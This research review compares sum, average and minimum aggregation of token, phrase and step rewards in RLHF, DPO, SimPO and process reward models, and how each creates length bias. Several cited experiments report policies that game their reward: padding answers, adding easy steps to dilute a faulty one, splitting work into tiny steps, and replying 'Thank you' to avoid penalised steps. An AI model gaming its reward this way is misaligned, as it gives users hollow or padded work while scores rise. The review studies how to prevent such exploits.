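Averaging scored 0.24 points higher than summing on CNN/DailyMail and 0.35 points higher on XSum. Both gaps exceed the standard deviation between training runs, which was below 0.1, but they are small compared with the gain of about 2 points that averaging achieved over ordinary supervised training. The preferences came from an automatic metric, so the experiment is not evidence that people average when they compare segments.

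The summarising model also had no opportunity to pad, because it learned to reproduce the reference summaries. The token rewards only determined how much each word of a reference counted, and these weights always added up to one. The experiment therefore tests whether a rule helps the reward network find the important words, not whether a model trained on the rewards writes too much.

Yang and colleagues' formula for the soft minimum penalises longer texts, although they suggest that the rule works well because length does not confound it. At β = 2, doubling the length of a text with uniform tokens lowers its soft minimum by 1.4 × C, while raising every token's reward from 0 to 1 increases it by only 1 × C. The soft maximum favours longer texts just as strongly. Because rewards are confined to this range, both rules are close to a plain average plus or minus a term for length, so the gap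 between them in the table may have more to do with length than with the best and worst words. But the size of the length term, which β sets, hardly mattered for the soft minimum. When Yang and colleagues varied β from 0.25 to 4 on CNN/DailyMail, the mean of three ROUGE scores stayed between 32.47 and 32.51.

In another task, the model wrote five-word prompts to help a larger model classify text. All prompts were equally long, so the sum and the average were the same rule. The soft maximum did slightly better than the average on two datasets and slightly worse on the third, but chance could explain these differences. Yang and colleagues had expected the soft maximum to do well because one key word, such as "Category", can make a prompt work.

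A reward learner can also estimate how much each step should count. The Preference Transformer, a 2023 method for robotics, learns both the rewards and the weights used to sum them. But as Yang and colleagues point out, it assumes that the two trajectories are equally long, so its data can't be used to test whether raters take duration into account.

### Averaging in the reward model and summing in the policy

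A reward model that scores answers by their average reward per token can predict every human choice correctly and still train the policy, the model that learns from its rewards, to write the answer people rejected. Suppose people prefer an answer with 10 tokens worth 0.9 each to one with 20 tokens worth 0.6 each. The reward model also ranks the short answer first because its average is higher. But reinforcement learning normally maximises the sum of rewards, which is 9 for the short answer and 12 for the long one, so the policy learns to write the long one.

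Subtracting 0.3 from every token's reward would make both sums 6. Subtracting 0.5 would make them 4 for the short answer and 2 for the long one, so the short answer would win. A constant shift doesn't change the difference between the averages, so we can't tell from the preferences which of these reward functions is right. But how much the policy writes depends on which one is used.

In *Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model*, Yin, Yang and colleagues (2025) split each answer into phrases of a few words, starting a new phrase wherever a language model found the next token hard to predict. They trained the reward model on the average phrase score, because the preferred answers in their data seemed better on average. They then trained the policy on the sum of the phrase scores, with the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model.

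Before that training, they normalised the phrase rewards by subtracting a mean and dividing by a standard deviation, which sets the constant that the averaging model does not determine. Their preferred version uses a different mean and standard deviation for each position in the answer. The table shows results for Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion parameters) under this method and several alternatives. The win rate is measured against a fixed reference model, judged by a language model and adjusted for length.

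| Reward for the policy | Mean answer length (characters) | Length-adjusted win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 1,473 | 18.9% |
| One score from an ordinary reward model | 2,164 | 27.1% |
| Phrase rewards, normalised by position and split evenly over tokens | 2,257 | 31.1% |
| Phrase rewards with one mean and standard deviation for all positions | 2,420 | 17.3% |
| Phrase rewards without normalisation | 2,446 | 19.6% |
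| Whole phrase reward on one token | 2,666 | 26.0% |
| Phrase reward repeated on every token | 1,795 | 26.3% |
| Average phrase reward, given once for the whole answer | 2,079 | 27.2% |

Subtracting a single mean from phrase rewards left answers almost as long as they were without normalisation. One likely reason is that the mean was calculated from existing answers. As the policy improves, most of its phrases score above that mean, so adding another phrase usually raises the total reward. Yin and colleagues also found that phrase rewards vary systematically with position, which a single mean cannot correct for.

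The even split and the version that puts the whole reward on one token give an answer the same total reward, but the second produced answers 18 per cent longer. Length therefore depends on how the training algorithm passes credit to individual tokens as well as on the total. Yin and colleagues found that overlong answers usually contained a few phrases with very negative rewards. They think the zeros on surrounding tokens diluted this signal when the whole reward was on one token, and that repeating the reward on every token made it too strong.

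The last row removes the mismatch by using the average in both stages. Answers were 8 per cent shorter than with the summed phrase rewards, but the win rate was also lower. The mismatch therefore did little harm in this experiment when the normalisation was suitable. Without suitable normalisation, answers were longer and the win rate was close to its starting value.

Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models via Fine-grained Supervision*, also average token rewards in the preference model and then give each token its own reward in policy training. Each of their comparisons pairs an answer with a lightly edited version of it. The two versions have nearly the same length, so averaging and summing rank them the same way, but the policy can write answers of any length. Its win rate was 51.6 per cent, compared with 51.2 per cent with a single reward for the whole answer,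 a difference well within the margin of error.

Fixing the total reward before dividing it among the tokens removes the mismatch. *S2T-RLHF* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides the score that an ordinary reward model gives the whole answer, first among the sentences and then among the tokens of each sentence. An answer that scores 3 has a total reward of 3 whether it contains 50 tokens or 500. Padding then increases the total reward only if it raises the score of the whole answer, which it will still do if the reward model favors longer answers.

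### Token sums in direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, trains a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. It starts from a copy of the model, the reference, and scores an answer by how much likelier the trained model is to write it than the reference is. The probability of an answer is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm of this ratio is a sum:

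score = β × Σ log [ π(yₜ) / π_ref(yₜ) ]

Here π(yₜ) and π_ref(yₜ) are the probabilities that the two models give to token t after the preceding text. DPO puts the difference between two such scores into the logistic formula. DPO is therefore the summing model with a log-ratio as the reward of each token.

If the trained model makes every token of an answer 1 per cent more likely, each log-ratio is about 0.01. At β = 0.1, this adds 0.1 to the score of a 100-token answer and 1 to the score of a 1,000-token answer. Against an answer with a score of zero, the predicted chance of being preferred is 52 per cent for the shorter answer and 73 per cent for the longer one. Small changes across many tokens can therefore easily fit a preference for a long answer. An ordinary reward function can add a constant to the score of every possible token, but the model cannot, because the probabilities of all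 possible next tokens add up to one. To make long answers more likely in general, the model has to lower the probability of stopping.

*SimPO* (2024) replaces the sum with an average and drops the reference model. As *RainbowPO* (2024) sets it out, the quantity inside the logistic function is

(β/L₁) log π(y₁) − (β/L₂) log π(y₂) − γ

where y₁ is the preferred answer, y₂ is the rejected one, L₁ and L₂ are their lengths in tokens, and γ is a margin by which the preferred answer should win. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, gives two reasons for the change: the reference model takes up memory and computing time, and its log-ratio is not the quantity that matters when the model generates text.

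Removing the division by length hurt SimPO's results more than removing any other part of the method. Without the division, the model's likelihoods rose much more strongly with length, and the model tended to rank pairs incorrectly when the preferred answer was shorter.

Suppose the preferred answer has 200 tokens, the rejected one has 100, and every token has a log-probability of −1. The averages are equal, but the sums are −200 and −100. For the longer answer to have the higher sum, its average log-probability has to rise above −0.5, which means the typical token probability has to go from 37 to more than 61 per cent. Training on sums therefore inflates the token probabilities in long preferred answers. If the shorter answer is the preferred one, its sum is already higher by 100, so the model learns almost nothing from the pair.

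DPO does not have this problem at the start of training because the trained model and the reference are identical, so every log-ratio is zero and answers of all lengths have the same score. The SimPO experiment is good evidence that a method needs to divide by length once it drops the reference model, but weaker evidence about how much DPO would gain from doing so.

One drawback of dividing by length is that a single wrong digit counts for a tenth as much in a 1,000-token answer as in a 100-token one. If the labels favour long answers, averaging also does not remove that preference, because the model can still fit it by making the tokens of long answers more likely.

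### Sums, averages and minimums in reasoning

A process reward model scores each step of a solution to a problem, usually by estimating whether the step is correct. When developers use one to choose the best of several finished solutions, they rarely add up the scores. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) follows earlier work in multiplying the step scores for models that output probabilities and taking the lowest score for the others. In agents that analyse data, however, the sum and the mean are typical, according to *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026).

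*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (2025) compared four rules for choosing among solutions to mathematics problems. The mean did slightly better than the minimum, and the maximum did poorly, since one good step does not make up for an error elsewhere. The paper nevertheless uses the minimum, on the grounds that one error invalidates a proof.

The choice matters more when a model trains on the scores, because it can change its steps to suit the rule. Suppose a solution has four steps that each score 0.95 and a faulty one that scores 0.2, and the model adds fifteen easy steps that each score 0.95.

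| Rule | Score before | Score after | An extra step raises the score if its own score is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 4.0 | 18.25 | above zero |
| Average | 0.80 | 0.91 | above the current average |
| Minimum | 0.20 | 0.20 | (never) |
| Maximum | 0.95 | 0.95 | above the current best |
| Product of probabilities | 0.16 | 0.08 | (never) |

With averaging, adding mediocre steps no longer raises a segment's score, but adding easy ones still does. For the same reason, adding a milder ending to an ordeal improves its average.

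Fan, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Rewarding Reasoning, Not Answers*, observed the effect when they trained Llama-3.1-8B on medical multiple-choice questions using step scores but no correct answers. Rewarding the lowest step score raised accuracy by 8.5 percentage points, and the reward levelled off at about 0.74. Rewarding the mean eventually lowered accuracy to 0.9 points below the untrained model, even though the mean step score climbed almost to its maximum of 1. They attribute this failure to dilution, as in the table: the model can surround a bad step with good ones instead of correcting it.

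A model can also exploit an average by changing what counts as a step. *ScalePRM* (2025) tested a reward in which the overall verdict on a solution counted for 60 per cent and the average correctness of its steps for 40 per cent. Models learned to break simple operations into many tiny, correct steps. The reward rose steadily during training, but this reward design gave the lowest accuracy of the four that the paper compared.

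In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on step scores from a reward model trained on human annotations. When they summed the rewards, training collapsed after 25 updates, and the average score on five mathematics benchmarks fell from 39.5 before training to about 30 by update 80. When they used the minimum reward instead of the sum, the model reached 49.3. Adding a check of the final answer for a tenth of the problems raised this to 53.3.

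Summing the step scores caused problems besides padding. Planning steps tended to get high scores, while calculation steps could go wrong, so the summed reward taught the model to plan and never solve anything. Using the minimum instead gives the lowest score to the worst step and every step before it, and gives nothing to the steps after it.

The minimum also creates a length bias, but towards shorter solutions. If every step has a 5 per cent chance of being faulty, a ten-step solution has a 60 per cent chance of being free of faults, and a twenty-step solution has a 36 per cent chance. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, training on step scores alone always broke down eventually, even with the minimum. In the run that reached 49.3, this happened at update 270, when the model began to give empty or irrelevant replies such as "Thank you", which contained no step that the reward model would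 mark as wrong. In another version, the method for comparing answers penalised those with more steps, and the model learned to put everything into one very long step.

These experiments are informative about how learners exploit each rule, but human raters played little part in them. They also don't justify using a minimum for a robot's walk, because one stumble does not spoil the rest of the walk in the way that one error makes a proof wrong, however long it is.

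### Taking length out of a reward model

Other researchers do not change the aggregation rule but try to remove length bias from a reward model that scores whole answers. Success depends on knowing the direction of the bias. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) found in *One Bias After Another* that this direction differs between models.

One test of reward models used school mathematics problems, where an answer can be longer without being more or less correct. Each problem had three generated answers, which were an incorrect answer, a correct answer of similar length (184 and 171 words on average) and a wordy version of the correct answer (477 words). An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often whether the correct answer is normal or wordy. An older model based on DeBERTa did no better than chance with the normal version, but often chose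 the wordy one. Several newer models had the opposite bias and were more likely to prefer the incorrect answer when the correct one was wordy. Their developers had selected the training data to remove a preference for wordiness, and seem to have overcorrected.

Three of the four newer models belong to the Skywork family. Length had hardly affected a Skywork model in Hou and colleagues' comparisons of scientific answers, so neutrality toward length on one kind of text may not carry over to another.

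Fein and colleagues' remedy changes the reward model's internal activity. They average this activity over wordy correct answers, subtract the average over concise ones, and treat the difference as the direction that represents wordiness. They then remove the part of the activity along this direction before the model computes a score. The correction narrowed the gap for models with either bias, without reducing accuracy on the concise answers or significantly changing results on a general benchmark. The same technique worked for a bias against expressions of uncertainty, but not for sycophancy or for a preference for the style of particular language models.

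A simpler remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every token. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct with a Skywork reward model and subtracted 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, with four training runs at each setting. The penalty shortened the answers, but the model also expressed more confidence, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, a set of open-ended factual questions, fell. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, did not change. Without the penalty, confidence and TriviaQA accuracy stayed where they had been before training, so the penalty must have caused both changes.

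Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. Length, confidence and flattery tend to occur together in answers that reward models score highly, so when a penalty discourages one of them, training favors the others more strongly. The link may be more direct in this case, since hedging takes words and a model trained to be brief may drop the hedges first. The reward model was also one of the five that Fein and colleagues tested, so it may have had little preference for length left to correct.

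The usual tests would miss such a side effect. Suppose a developer measures how strongly reward depends on length in a fixed set of answers and subtracts that amount. The dependence is then zero on those answers by construction, but the trained policy writes different answers, in which length and the other traits may be related differently. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can always distinguish a successful correction from one that moves the bias elsewhere or overshoots, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. Developers can distinguish them by testing the answers that the trained policy writes and measuring several traits at once.

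They reviewed 30 published corrections and found none that reported this evidence. Some of these corrections may well work, but a lower correlation between reward and length is not enough to show that they do.

### Matching the correction to the raters

Averaging rewards in the preference model corrects for raters who neglect duration. It can fit the earlier example of good and bad walking exactly, but someone still has to set the constant before an agent trains on the rewards.

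For text, the designer can avoid choosing a zero point for reward by giving the policy one averaged score per answer or by dividing a fixed total among the tokens. Neither method suits a walking robot, because a robot that takes one perfect step and then ends the episode has a perfect average. Its rewards have to add up over time, so the designer must set the zero point using other information, such as the known cost of running the robot or raters' answers about when they would prefer to switch it off. If raters are indifferent between switching the robot off and letting it walk with a mild limp, and the averaging model gives the limp −0.2 per step, adding 0.2 to every step makes the limp worth zero, the same as switching off.

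Length penalties and the removal of a wordiness direction address the opposite error, in which raters or reward models favour length beyond what the content deserves. They don't correct for raters who fail to count extra time against a segment, unless the designer uses knowledge of the task to set the penalty. Averaging is a poor remedy for labels that favour length, because a reward model that scores whole answers has no steps to average, and one that scores tokens can fit the preference by giving higher scores to the tokens of long answers.

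Which remedy a dataset needs depends on how its raters treat additional material of the same quality, both good and bad. Applying a length penalty to labels from raters who already ignore length will teach the agent to hurry. If the raters do count every step, averaging their labels will discard their judgments about duration.
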